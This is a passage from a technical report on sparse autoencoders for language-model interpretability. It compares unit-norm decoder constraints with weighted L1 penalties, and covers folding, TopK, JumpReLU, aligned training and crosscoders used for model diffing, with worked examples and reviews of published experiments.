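The distinction matters when comparing latents. Suppose that, on the input above, a second latent has an activation of 5 and a column of length 0.2. It has a larger raw activation than the first latent (5 versus 3) but adds less to the reconstruction (1.0 versus 1.5). Before folding, a list of the strongest latents on a token, or a rule that ignores activations below a fixed value, can therefore give misleading results.

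Folding multiplies all of a latent's activations by the same positive number, so it does not change which inputs activate the latent, how often it activates, or which text activates it most strongly. The angle between two decoder columns also stays the same.

The effect of steering depends on the decoder's scale if the researcher specifies an absolute strength. Adding 5d_i to a model's internal state shifts it by 5 if the decoder column d_i has length 1, but by only 0.5 if d_i has length 0.1. Jedryszek and Crook's multiplier of 5 shifted the state by 5 for every latent because their decoder columns had unit length.

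Setting the strength as a multiple of the latent's own largest activation avoids this problem, since rescaling changes the strength and the largest activation by the same factor. Templeton and colleagues used this method to set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its largest activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A given multiple produces the same shift before and after folding, but the shift still varies between latents because their maximum contributions differ.

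Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that equal activations in two dictionaries (sets of learned decoder columns) need not be equal interventions. To compare dictionaries, they recommend recording the decoder lengths, how the researchers centred and scaled the input, whether activations can be negative, and how an intervention strength translates into a change in the model's activations.

Folding corrects for the lengths of the decoder columns but not for the scale of the data. Anthropic scales its data to an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries in an activation vector, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale theirs to a mean squared length of 1. If a model's activation vectors have 512 entries and a typical length of 45.2 (twice √512), the first method divides them by 2 and the second by 45.2. A folded activation of 0.5 then represents a vector of length 1 in the model's own units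 under the first method and 22.6 under the second.

The same difference affects λ. Multiplying the data by s multiplies the best achievable squared error at a given sparsity by s², but it multiplies the lengths in the penalty only by s, so λ must also be multiplied by s to keep the same balance. For vectors with 512 entries, a λ of 5 at Anthropic's scale corresponds to about 0.22 at Google DeepMind's. The weighted penalty makes the loss independent of how each latent's scale is divided between encoder and decoder, but the input scale must still be fixed before comparing values of λ.

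## What have experiments shown about the two fixes?

The unit-norm constraint and the weighted penalty have the same minimum loss, so any difference in their results must come from how training proceeds. No published experiment appears to isolate that difference for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. Anthropic got better autoencoders after switching to the weighted penalty, but it changed much of its training method at the same time. Google DeepMind ran the closest comparison, on a different kind of autoencoder, and found a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction with either fix. Its autoencoders with the weighted penalty did not need resampling of dead latents.

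### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's high opinion of the weighted penalty is based on training loss. Its researchers tested changes across several values of λ, numbers of latents and sizes of language model, looking for those that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% or made training simpler at about the same loss. They did not publish how much each change contributed.

With many latents, Anthropic's 2023 method often gave a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. With the new method, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew to several million, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead. However, the new method also changed the initialisation, the data scaling and the schedules for λ and the learning rate. Several of these changes could reduce the number of dead latents even without the change to the penalty.

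Anthropic also published results for nine autoencoders, each with 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps. Six of them appear below. The MLP is a layer's block of neurons, and the residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A value of 1 means it predicts as well as it does with the originals.

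| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 0.983 |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 0.964 |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 0.914 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

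These results show that λ still controls sparsity when the norms of the decoder columns are unconstrained. Raising λ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by about 5 on the MLP and by about 9 on the residual stream. But Anthropic published no unit-norm runs with the same settings, so we can't tell which method works better. Bricken and colleagues' earlier autoencoders aren't comparable because they used different data scaling and a different loss convention, which changes the meaning of λ.

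A fair comparison also needs more than one run with each fix. Anthropic found that training for twice as long with half as many latents could change the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lower L0 by 30%. So a single run with each fix could show a large difference in L0 that has little to do with the fixes. Training several autoencoders at different values of λ and comparing the whole curves would be more reliable.

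### Google DeepMind's gated autoencoders

Google DeepMind's comparison used gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed to reduce shrinkage. In a ReLU autoencoder, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. A gated autoencoder computes two numbers. The first, w_i·x + b_i, only switches the latent on or off. The second sets the size of the activation, and uses the same encoder row multiplied by a learned factor, with its own bias. The sparsity penalty applies only to the positive part of the first number, so it does not directly affect the size of the activations in the output.

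An on/off switch has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the main reconstruction error can't train the switch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses g_i as the activations. In the original design, the second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error trains the encoder but not the decoder columns. The columns have length 1 throughout.

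In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained gated autoencoders with the weighted penalty λ Σ g_i‖d_i‖ and free columns. They unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary loss for this version. The following original calculation suggests why that matters. Suppose the encoder weights have settled, so that their gradients are zero. Three parts of the loss could then change a column's length:

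- The main error has no effect on the length. The latent's magnitude settings have already adjusted to the best size, so a slightly longer column would not reduce the error.
- The weighted penalty shortens the column with strength λE[g_i].
- The auxiliary reconstruction suffers from shrinkage, because the penalty acts on its activations. If the decoder receives its gradient, that gradient lengthens the column with strength λE[g_i].

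The last two effects cancel if training uses both or neither. Freezing the decoder in only one place leaves a steady push on the column's length:

| Decoder in the auxiliary loss | Column length in the penalty | Net effect on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | None |
| Frozen | Frozen | None |
| Frozen | Trained | Shortens |
| Trained | Frozen | Lengthens |

If researchers only replaced the penalty in the original design, they would get the third row. The decoder columns would keep getting shorter and the encoder would have to keep growing to compensate, which is the reverse of the drift under a plain L1 penalty. One of the researchers reported that the first two options performed about equally well, and clearly better than freezing the decoder in only one place.

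For the comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens, at several sparsity levels and at three depths in the model. They measured how much the language model's prediction error rose on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

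On the residual stream, the two versions had a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The researcher who reported on the freezing options had earlier described the weighted version as marginally worse when both used the same improved initialisation and the same gradual rise in λ, as they did in the published comparison.

The two versions differed more in their dead latents, meaning those active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. The unit-norm version needed resampling, which periodically restarts dead latents, and even then about 40% of its latents after layer 20 were dead. The weighted version did not need resampling to avoid dead latents.

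These runs are better evidence than Anthropic's because the two versions share a model, a dataset and most training settings. But the weighted version's columns started at length 0.1 instead of 1, and Adam turns short columns faster, so the starting length may explain part of the improvement in dead latents. The researchers also ran Adam without its running average of gradients (β₁ = 0). This removes one way in which old gradients can disturb a unit-length column, so the constraint might do slightly worse with the more common setting, which keeps the average.

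The results also may not carry over to plain ReLU autoencoders. In a gated autoencoder, the penalty acts on the gate, and the main reconstruction can recover from shrinkage. In a ReLU autoencoder, the penalty and the reconstruction error both act on the same activation.

### The missing comparison on plain ReLU autoencoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained plain ReLU autoencoders with each fix under otherwise identical settings. The main benchmarks and libraries do not compare the two either. Researchers still use both fixes. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, trained ReLU autoencoders in 2026 with unit-length columns and a projected gradient.

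Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven methods and scored them on eight measures. They list one ReLU method and credit it to Anthropic's April 2024 notes, but their background section describes the standard ReLU autoencoder as having normalised decoder columns. Jedryszek and Crook call unit-length columns a default in SAEBench's implementations. If a paper uses "the SAEBench baseline", readers may therefore be unsure which fix it used.

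The ReLU autoencoders had the worst loss recovered of the seven methods, and other methods beat them on five of the eight measures. They did best on one test, which measures how well a single latent can identify a given concept, but only with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The researchers trained only one kind of ReLU autoencoder, so we can't tell how much of the overall weakness comes from shrinkage and how much from the way they controlled the column lengths.

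In SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents of increasing size, had a slightly worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than some other methods but were much better at separating concepts. The two fixes could likewise have the same reconstruction error but differ in how useful their latents are, which is a reason to compare them on more than reconstruction.

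Karvonen and colleagues trained their autoencoders with the open-source library *dictionary learning*, which includes ConstrainedAdam, a version of Adam that can hold decoder columns at length 1. The library's support for this constraint does not show which fix works better, and the guide to SAELens does not compare the two.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on synthetic data, and its L1 baseline also follows the Anthropic notes. The baseline raises λ over the first third of training, then adjusts it automatically until L0 reaches a chosen target. This adjustment would help compare the two fixes, because each pair of autoencoders could then have the same L0.

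Two other experiments vary the decoder constraint, but neither tests the weighted penalty. In Jedryszek and Crook's handwritten-digit experiment, described earlier, far more latents had a close match in another run after they added unit-length decoder columns and tied initialisation at the same time. On a stricter test, which requires the encoder rows to match as well as the decoder columns, the share of latents with a match rose only from 0% to 1.7%.

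The second experiment, in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), comes closer to an ablation of decoder normalisation. It uses autoencoders whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and some versions rescale the reconstruction to the length of the input. With that rescaling, the autoencoders explained 55.0–55.8% of the variance and had no dead latents, whether or not the encoder rows and decoder columns had unit length. Without it, about 89% of latents died and the variance explained fell to 8–14%. Unit-length columns made almost no difference when another part of the autoencoder already set the scale. The experiment does not show what unit-length columns do in a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, where activations have no upper limit and only the weights determine the scale.

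### Aligned training and the alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung call the dot product w_i·d_i the latent's alignment score. Their method, aligned training, combines the weighted penalty with their constraint that this score equals 1.

The score measures how strongly a latent responds to the direction it adds to the output. If the input is g times the latent's unit-length decoder column, the activation is g(w_i·d_i) + b_i. The activation rises by 1 for each unit of g when the score is 1, but does not depend on g when the score is 0, which means the latent responds to some other direction in the input.

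Brzozowski and Chung motivate the value 1 with an example that has one input, one latent, no biases and no penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires x = (w·x)d, so x must be a multiple of d. Writing x = αd gives αd = α(w·d)d, and therefore w·d = 1.

By this report's own calculation, the L1 loss also leads to an alignment score of 1 when a latent acts alone. For an input of size g along a unit-length decoder column, the best activation under the penalty is g − λ/2, as in the discussion of shrinkage. An encoder row equal to the decoder column has an alignment score of 1, and with a bias of −λ/2 it gives exactly this activation.

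The constraint limits how a latent's encoder row relates to its decoder column, but it does not fix the latent's scale, so it cannot replace the weighted penalty. If we rescale each latent so that its column has unit length, the part of the row that points along the column must have length 1, and the rest of the row is free. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, the constraint removes one degree of freedom from each row and leaves 2,303.

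Brzozowski and Chung enforce the constraint by computing the encoder row from a free vector a_i:

w_i = a_i + ((1 − a_i·d_i)/‖d_i‖²) d_i

For example, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), the dot product a·d is 0.6. The formula adds 0.4 times d to a, giving w = (1.24, 0.32). The score is 1.24 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 1. An ordinary optimiser can train a_i, the biases and the decoder columns, so the method needs no projection step and has no new settings to tune.

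The constraint still allows the encoder row and the decoder column to point in very different directions. For example, if the column is d = (1, 0), the row w = (1, 5) has a score of 1 but makes an angle of 79 degrees with the column. Tied weights rule this out by making the two vectors equal. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests with 16,384 latents, tied weights reduced the number of dead latents but made the reconstruction worse, while aligned training reduced dead latents and improved the reconstruction.

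A score of exactly 1 is also not ideal in every autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive an equation that every active latent must satisfy. Write r for the part of the input that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and leave out the decoder bias. Substituting x = Σ f_j d_j + r into the encoder formula gives

(w_i·d_i − 1) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·d_j) f_j + b_i + w_i·r = 0

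The sum is the response of latent i to the directions that other active latents represent. The score should be 1 only if the last three terms cancel. For example, the earlier latent with a bias of −0.5 reconstructed an input of 2.5 correctly because its encoder row was 20% longer than its decoder column, which gives a score of 1.2. Aligned training rules out this solution, so the latent must leave an error of 0.5 unless its encoder row also responds to other latents that tend to be active at the same time.

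### Results of aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of on each input. They used three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and 50 million tokens per run. For the ReLU autoencoders, they compared standard and aligned training at four values of λ, with the weighted penalty in both.

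Aligned ReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better at matched L0 in both models, at all three sizes and all four values of λ. They also did better in a longer test on Gemma with 500 million tokens and 65,000 latents, which included autoencoders from SAEBench. The improvement is therefore less likely to have come only from short training. Brzozowski and Chung present the differences as curves and don't give an average gain.

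Standard ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 latents had roughly 20% dead latents, and aligned ones had almost none. The constraint does not guarantee this result, because it leaves the bias free, and a latent with a score of 1 and a very negative bias would never activate. Anthropic's autoencoders, also trained with the weighted penalty, had less than 1% dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung used a learning rate six times as high as Anthropic's default and about 24,000 steps instead of 200,000. Dead latents therefore depend heavily on the rest of the training method, and the benefit of alignment might be smaller with a different baseline.

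Brzozowski and Chung tested how well autoencoders trained from different random seeds agree by matching each decoder column in one with the most similar column in another. Aligned training gave closer matches than standard training for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders on Gemma with 65,000 latents. The gap appeared early and lasted throughout training. They attribute some of the disagreement between standard runs to the rescaling symmetry. Rescaling doesn't change the angle between two columns, so it can't affect this measure directly, but it could affect how fast each column learns.

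Brzozowski and Chung also used a SAEBench test called spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier on data where, for example, profession and gender are correlated, then switch off the latents that represent gender. With a good autoencoder, the classifier loses its information about gender but keeps its information about profession. On Pythia, aligned training scored higher at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was increasingly better above that. The Gemma results are evidence against Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, since a higher L0 means that more latents are active on each input, so the autoencoder is less selective.

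Aligned training also worked with p-annealing, which makes the penalty approach L0 during training. On Pythia, with three random seeds, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, while combining the two methods left almost none. The combination usually explained more of the variance, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the language model's loss at the highest sparsity.

The evidence that alignment makes latents easier to interpret is weaker. Across autoencoders for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, alignment scores fell into two groups, one close to 0. Jedryszek and Crook measured the angle between rows and columns instead, and saw two groups in TopK autoencoders with a penalty on squared weights but not in BatchTopK autoencoders with the same penalty. The pattern may therefore depend on the training method and the measure.

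In a set of ReLU autoencoders for Pythia, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a larger autoencoder, and 0.32 with an automated interpretability score. For the interpretability score, a language model judged how well a written explanation predicted a latent's activations. Based on the squared correlations, a linear relationship with alignment accounts for about 42% of the variation in the first measure and 10% in the second.

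These correlations come from autoencoders whose training did not constrain their alignment scores. Useful latents may become aligned because they represent real features. If so, forcing a poor latent to have a score of 1 would not necessarily make it useful. Interpretability scores for the aligned autoencoders would test this more directly, but Brzozowski and Chung do not report any.

Their experiments cover two model families and do not show whether the benefits last in larger models. They also did not train any version with the unit-norm constraint, so the results do not show which of the two fixes works better. Adding such a version would take little compute, since each of their 50-million-token runs took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

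## Does scale still matter with TopK, JumpReLU and multi-layer dictionaries?

Newer sparse autoencoders mostly limit the number of active latents directly and do not penalize the size of their activations, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns does not lower the training loss. However, a column's length can still affect which latents are active and how accurately training sets their thresholds. Researchers also use the lengths as a source of information in dictionaries that reconstruct several layers or models at once.

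### TopK

TopK keeps only the k largest activations on each input. Gao and colleagues point out that, without encoder biases, this is equivalent to a threshold that changes with each input so that exactly k latents exceed it. All the latents share this threshold, so rescaling one latent alone can change which latents exceed it.

Suppose k = 1 and two latents have perpendicular decoder columns d_1 and d_2 of length 1. For the input 3d_1 + 2d_2, the activations are 3 and 2. TopK keeps the first latent, which leaves a squared error of 4. If we halve the first latent's activation to 1.5 and double its decoder column, their product is unchanged, but TopK now keeps the second latent and the squared error rises to 9.

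A TopK autoencoder has only one free scaling factor in total, whereas a ReLU autoencoder has one for every latent. Dividing every activation by the same positive factor and multiplying every decoder column by it leaves the order of the activations and the output unchanged. The relative lengths of the columns still matter, because TopK ranks a latent with a column of length 2 as if its contribution to the reconstruction were half its actual size. Folding a TopK autoencoder with columns of different lengths multiplies its activations by different numbers, which can change which latents are selected and therefore the output.

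### The effect of normalising TopK decoders

Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK needs unit-length decoder columns. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents and k = 32 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with and without resetting the columns to length 1 after each step. Training also worked without normalisation, but normalisation slightly lowered the reconstruction error, so they kept it in all their TopK experiments, together with the projected gradient.

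The constraint cannot lower the best possible loss, because any autoencoder with unit-length columns is also allowed without the constraint and has the same loss. The improvement must therefore come from training.

The following original calculation suggests why free columns do little harm. Standard software computes the gradient as if the choice of latents were fixed, and under that assumption rescaling one latent leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. The earlier drift calculation therefore applies without its penalty term. Under gradient flow, ‖d_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² − b_i² stays constant, and the columns do not grow steadily as they do under a plain L1 penalty. Once the encoder weights have settled, the average gradient has no component along the column, so there is no steady push of the kind that disturbs Adam in an L1 autoencoder.

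The same calculation suggests why normalisation might still help. The gradient does not account for how a column's length affects which latents TopK selects, so training cannot optimise the lengths to give a useful ranking. The lengths depend on the initialisation and the updates, and they may lead TopK to select latents that contribute less to the reconstruction. With unit-length columns, TopK ranks latents by the size of their contributions. Gao and colleagues do not test this explanation.

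Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU autoencoders that used each of the standard fixes. On GPT-2 small they kept the decoder columns at unit length, and on GPT-4 they left the length free and included it in the L1 penalty. At the same sparsity and reconstruction error, TopK disturbed the language model's predictions less in both cases, so its advantage does not seem to depend on the fix, although they were less confident in the GPT-4 runs.

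Anthropic also left the column lengths free in the gated autoencoder but not in the TopK one when it replicated both results in June 2024. The two performed about equally well, and both had a much better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the standard L1 autoencoder.

The TopK autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 1% of tokens. There were 54 with k = 20 and 261 with k = 50, compared with 8 in a gated autoencoder with an L0 of 37. These results are preliminary, and the autoencoders differed in both their activation function and their treatment of the decoder, so we can't tell whether decoder column length contributed to the difference.

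### Ranking latents by their contribution

We can make TopK independent of scale by ranking latents by f_i‖d_i‖ instead of f_i. Rescaling a latent leaves this product unchanged, so TopK keeps the same latents and each one adds the same vector. In the example above, the first latent's score is 3 before and after rescaling.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) used this ranking to train 256 autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B. They cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, and each has about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. *Llama Scope* multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column only to choose the latents. The decoder then uses the original activations of the chosen latents.

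This replaces both the reset to unit length and the projected gradient. He et al. conjecture that projecting the gradient adds noise to Adam's running average and makes training less efficient. The calculation above suggests a smaller effect under TopK. Once the encoder has settled, the component the projection removes averages zero, so removing it should make little difference.

The columns start at length √(2n/m), where n is the number of input entries and m is the number of latents. As calculated earlier, this length makes the first reconstruction about as large as the input. It is 0.5 for the smaller autoencoders, which have eight times as many latents as input entries, and 0.25 for the larger ones.

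After training, He and colleagues fold the decoder's column lengths into the encoder. They also replace TopK with one fixed threshold for all latents, chosen so that k latents are active on average. The second step depends on the first, because a single threshold treats latents consistently only if their activations are on the same scale.

### BatchTopK and the length of the input

BatchTopK pools the activations of all N inputs in a batch and keeps the kN largest. The same threshold applies across inputs as well as latents, so the length of each input vector also matters.

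With k = 1 and a batch of two inputs, BatchTopK keeps the two largest activations across the batch. If the activations are 3 and 2 on the first input and 2.5 and 1 on the second, it keeps the 3 and the 2.5, so each input has one active latent. If we double the first input and ignore the biases, its activations become 6 and 4. BatchTopK then keeps both of these, and the second input has no active latents. TopK would still keep one latent for each input.

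*Size Doesn't Matter* reports evidence that this competition affects what autoencoders learn. The study compared standard BatchTopK autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with autoencoders whose encoder uses the cosine similarity between the input and each encoder row, scaled by a learned power of the input's norm. The standard autoencoder's latents that had no counterpart in the cosine version were 22 times as active on the quarter of inputs with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest.

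At equal reconstruction quality, the best single latent for a concept identified it with 0.81 accuracy in the cosine version and 0.67 in the standard one. The cosine encoder also helped with ordinary TopK, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points, so pooling across the batch cannot be the only cause of the gain.

Scale still caused a problem in one variant, even though the decoder columns in these experiments had unit length. When the researchers let the row lengths vary in the cosine encoder, 93% of the latents died in a run on a late layer. They attribute this to the row lengths drifting, since no term in the loss limits them. Ordinary autoencoders with unit-length columns also leave the row lengths free but don't have this problem, so it may be specific to the cosine encoder.

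### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own positive threshold θ_i. The latent's pre-activation, its value before the activation function, is z_i = w_i·x + b_i. JumpReLU outputs z_i if z_i is greater than θ_i and zero otherwise. Unlike a negative bias in a ReLU, the threshold does not reduce the activations above it.

Each latent can now be rescaled separately, provided its threshold changes too:

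w_i → w_i/c_i, b_i → b_i/c_i, θ_i → θ_i/c_i, d_i → c_i d_i

The pre-activation and the threshold shrink by the same factor, so the latent is active on the same inputs and adds the same vector to the reconstruction. If the penalty is λ times the number of active latents, as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' method, the loss is also unchanged. With this penalty, the autoencoder doesn't need a unit-norm constraint on its decoder columns or a penalty term that includes their lengths.

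Training the thresholds does depend on scale, however. Raising θ_i slightly switches the latent off on inputs whose pre-activations lie just above it. This lowers the sparsity penalty by λ for each such input but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The gradient therefore depends on how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from the pre-activations in a window of fixed width ε centred on θ_i.

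They found that ε = 0.001 works well for data with a mean squared length of 1, and they also start the thresholds at 0.001. Rescaling moves the threshold but not the width of the window:

| Length of the column | Threshold | Window | Window relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0095 to 0.0105 | 95% to 105% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.0015 | 50% to 150% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | −0.0004 to 0.0006 | Below zero to 600% |

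All three latents compute the same thing. With the short column, few pre-activations fall in the window, so the estimate is noisy. With the long column, the window includes pre-activations far from the threshold, so the estimate is biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' code first applies a ReLU to the pre-activations to keep negative values from biasing the estimate. A window of width ε/‖d_i‖ would scale with the activations and give all three latents equivalent estimates.

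They also train the logarithm of the threshold, mainly to keep the threshold positive. An Adam step of a given size therefore changes the threshold by the same percentage whether the threshold is 0.01 or 0.0001, so this part of the method does not depend on scale.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their published JumpReLU autoencoders with unit-length decoder columns. They later found that removing this constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but they had not fully explored the consequences. This is plausible because their sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The other weights receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, so, as with TopK, nothing steadily pushes the columns to grow. Their lengths would then stay close enough to their starting values for the window to remain suitable.

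### Anthropic's January 2025 loss

In January 2025, Anthropic described a JumpReLU autoencoder with a different sparsity penalty. The researchers had not tested each choice extensively and offered the setup as a starting point for other groups. Its loss is the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σ tanh(c f_i‖d_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − f_i)‖d_i‖

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1, and Anthropic sets c = 4. Before multiplication by λ_S, a latent that adds a vector of length 0.1 has a penalty of 0.38. One that adds a vector of length 1 has a penalty of 0.999, which hardly changes if the vector becomes ten times longer. The sum is therefore close to the number of active latents, though very weak ones add less than 1, and it puts little pressure on strong activations to shrink.

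This penalty must include the column length, as L1 must. With tanh(c f_i) alone, a latent with activation 1 and a column of length 1 could lower its penalty from 0.999 to 0.04 by dividing its activation by 100 and lengthening its column by the same factor. Anthropic abandoned an earlier version of the tanh penalty because the latents were harder to interpret, although it improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction. By June 2024, its researchers suspected that the earlier results were less of a problem than they had thought.

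The third term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies to latents that are off. Judging by the term's name, f_i here means the pre-activation z_i, since the activation is always zero when a latent is off. If so, the term penalizes the distance between an inactive latent's pre-activation and its threshold, multiplied by the length of its column. Rescaling divides the distance by c_i and multiplies the length by c_i, so this term does not change either.

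The pre-act loss gives inactive latents a gradient, which an L1 penalty does not. Anthropic found it extremely helpful for reducing dead latents. It acts on almost every latent on every input, so its coefficient λ_P is only 0.000003, compared with a default of 20 for λ_S.

Rescaling a latent together with its threshold leaves the whole loss unchanged but changes the gradient estimate, because Anthropic also uses a window of fixed width, ε = 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the estimate only to train the thresholds. Anthropic lets the estimated gradient reach all the weights, so the column length can also affect how the encoder learns.

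The two windows are hard to compare directly because the groups scale their data and decoder columns differently. Anthropic draws each entry of a decoder column at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives the column an initial length of about 0.58. A window of width 2 in the activation then corresponds to 1.15 in the length of the vector that the latent adds. For inputs with 2,304 entries, scaled to a typical length of 48, this is 2.4% of the input's length. The window that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use is 0.1% of the input's length, so Anthropic's starts about 24 times as wide relative to the input.

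### Folding a latent that has a threshold

Anthropic folds the finished autoencoder and lists what happens to the encoder weights, the decoder columns and both biases. The list leaves out the threshold, which must change as well:

θ_i′ = θ_i‖d_i‖

Since Anthropic stores the logarithm t_i of the threshold, this means adding the logarithm of the length: t_i′ = t_i + log ‖d_i‖. To see why this matters, take two latents that both have a threshold of 1.5:

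| | Column length 0.5, pre-activation 2 | Column length 3, pre-activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before folding | On, adds a vector of length 1 | Off |
| Folded, threshold still 1.5 | Pre-activation 1, off | Pre-activation 3, on, adds a vector of length 3 |
| Folded, threshold also multiplied | Pre-activation 1, threshold 0.75, on, adds a vector of length 1 | Pre-activation 3, threshold 4.5, off |

If we leave the threshold alone, latents with short columns turn off on inputs where they should be active, and latents with long columns turn on where they should not, which changes both L0 and the reconstruction. Anthropic says its folded model makes identical predictions, so its code presumably rescales the threshold too. Anyone who implements only the listed steps would get a different autoencoder.

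### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several activation vectors from one set of latents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to study several layers of one model, or the same layer of two models. Each latent has one activation f_i(x) but a separate decoder column d_i^l for each layer or model l. The L1 penalty is

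λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖

Dividing a latent's activation by c_i and multiplying all its decoder columns by c_i leaves the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged. Lengthening only one column changes the reconstruction for that layer or model but not for the others. Each latent therefore still has one free scaling factor, but the ratios between its column lengths show how strongly it acts in each layer or model relative to the others.

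Requiring every column to have length 1 would erase this information. Suppose a concept should add a vector of length 6 in one model and 2 in the other. With one activation and two unit-length columns, the latent must add the same length in both. The best length is 4, which leaves a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. The problem is even worse for a latent that belongs to only one model, because it would also add something to the other model's reconstruction whenever it was active.

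We can still fold a crosscoder by using a single factor S_i for each latent, the sum of its column lengths. We multiply the latent's encoder weights by S_i and divide all its columns by S_i. For example, a latent with activation 2 and columns of length 3 and 1 becomes one with activation 8 and columns of length 0.75 and 0.25. It still adds vectors of length 6 and 2, and the column lengths keep their ratio of 3 to 1. By the same argument as for a single decoder, requiring each latent's column lengths to sum to 1 would give the same minimum loss as the weighted penalty.

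### False model-specific latents

Researchers use these ratios for model diffing, the study of how further training changes a model. Lindsey and colleagues compare a base model with its fine-tuned version through the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Here "chat" means the model after further training as a chat assistant. Δ is 0.5 when the two columns have equal length, 0.75 when the chat column is twice as long as the base column, and 1 when the base column has length zero. Rescaling a latent does not change Δ, because it multiplies both lengths by the same factor.

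*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this measure can be misleading when a crosscoder is trained with the L1 penalty. The paper describes two ways a concept shared by both models can appear specific to the chat model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. The penalty applies to the base column separately, so it can shrink that column to zero when the concept is weaker in the base model. For example, in the one-latent calculation from the discussion of shrinkage, suppose the concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, with λ = 1. The best contributions are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the chat model and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the base model. The measure then gives Δ = 1, although the concept is present in the base model at a quarter of its chat-model strength.

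The other is latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same concept in the two models. A shared latent with activation 1 and two columns of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A pair of latents, one for each model, could produce the same reconstruction with activations of 1, and their penalties would also total 2λ. The loss is the same, so training doesn't favor the shared latent, even though the pair doubles the number of active latents.

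Other penalties are also unchanged by rescaling. For example, we could multiply the activation by √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), the length of the two columns joined into one. The penalty would then be 1.41λ for the shared latent and 2λ for the pair, which would favour sharing, perhaps even for concepts that the two models represent separately.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, both with an L0 of about 100. The BatchTopK version ranks latents by f_i(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), extending the ranking in *Llama Scope* to two decoder columns. It has no penalty that could shrink the base column to zero, and a pair of decoupled latents takes two places in the selection where a shared latent takes one.

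In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents looked specific to the chat model, with Δ of at least 0.9. Minder and colleagues tested how well each latent's chat contribution, multiplied by the best-fitting constant, explained the base model's activations. They tested the part that the crosscoder reconstructed separately from the part it missed. A good fit to the missed part suggests complete shrinkage, and a good fit to the reconstructed part suggests decoupling.

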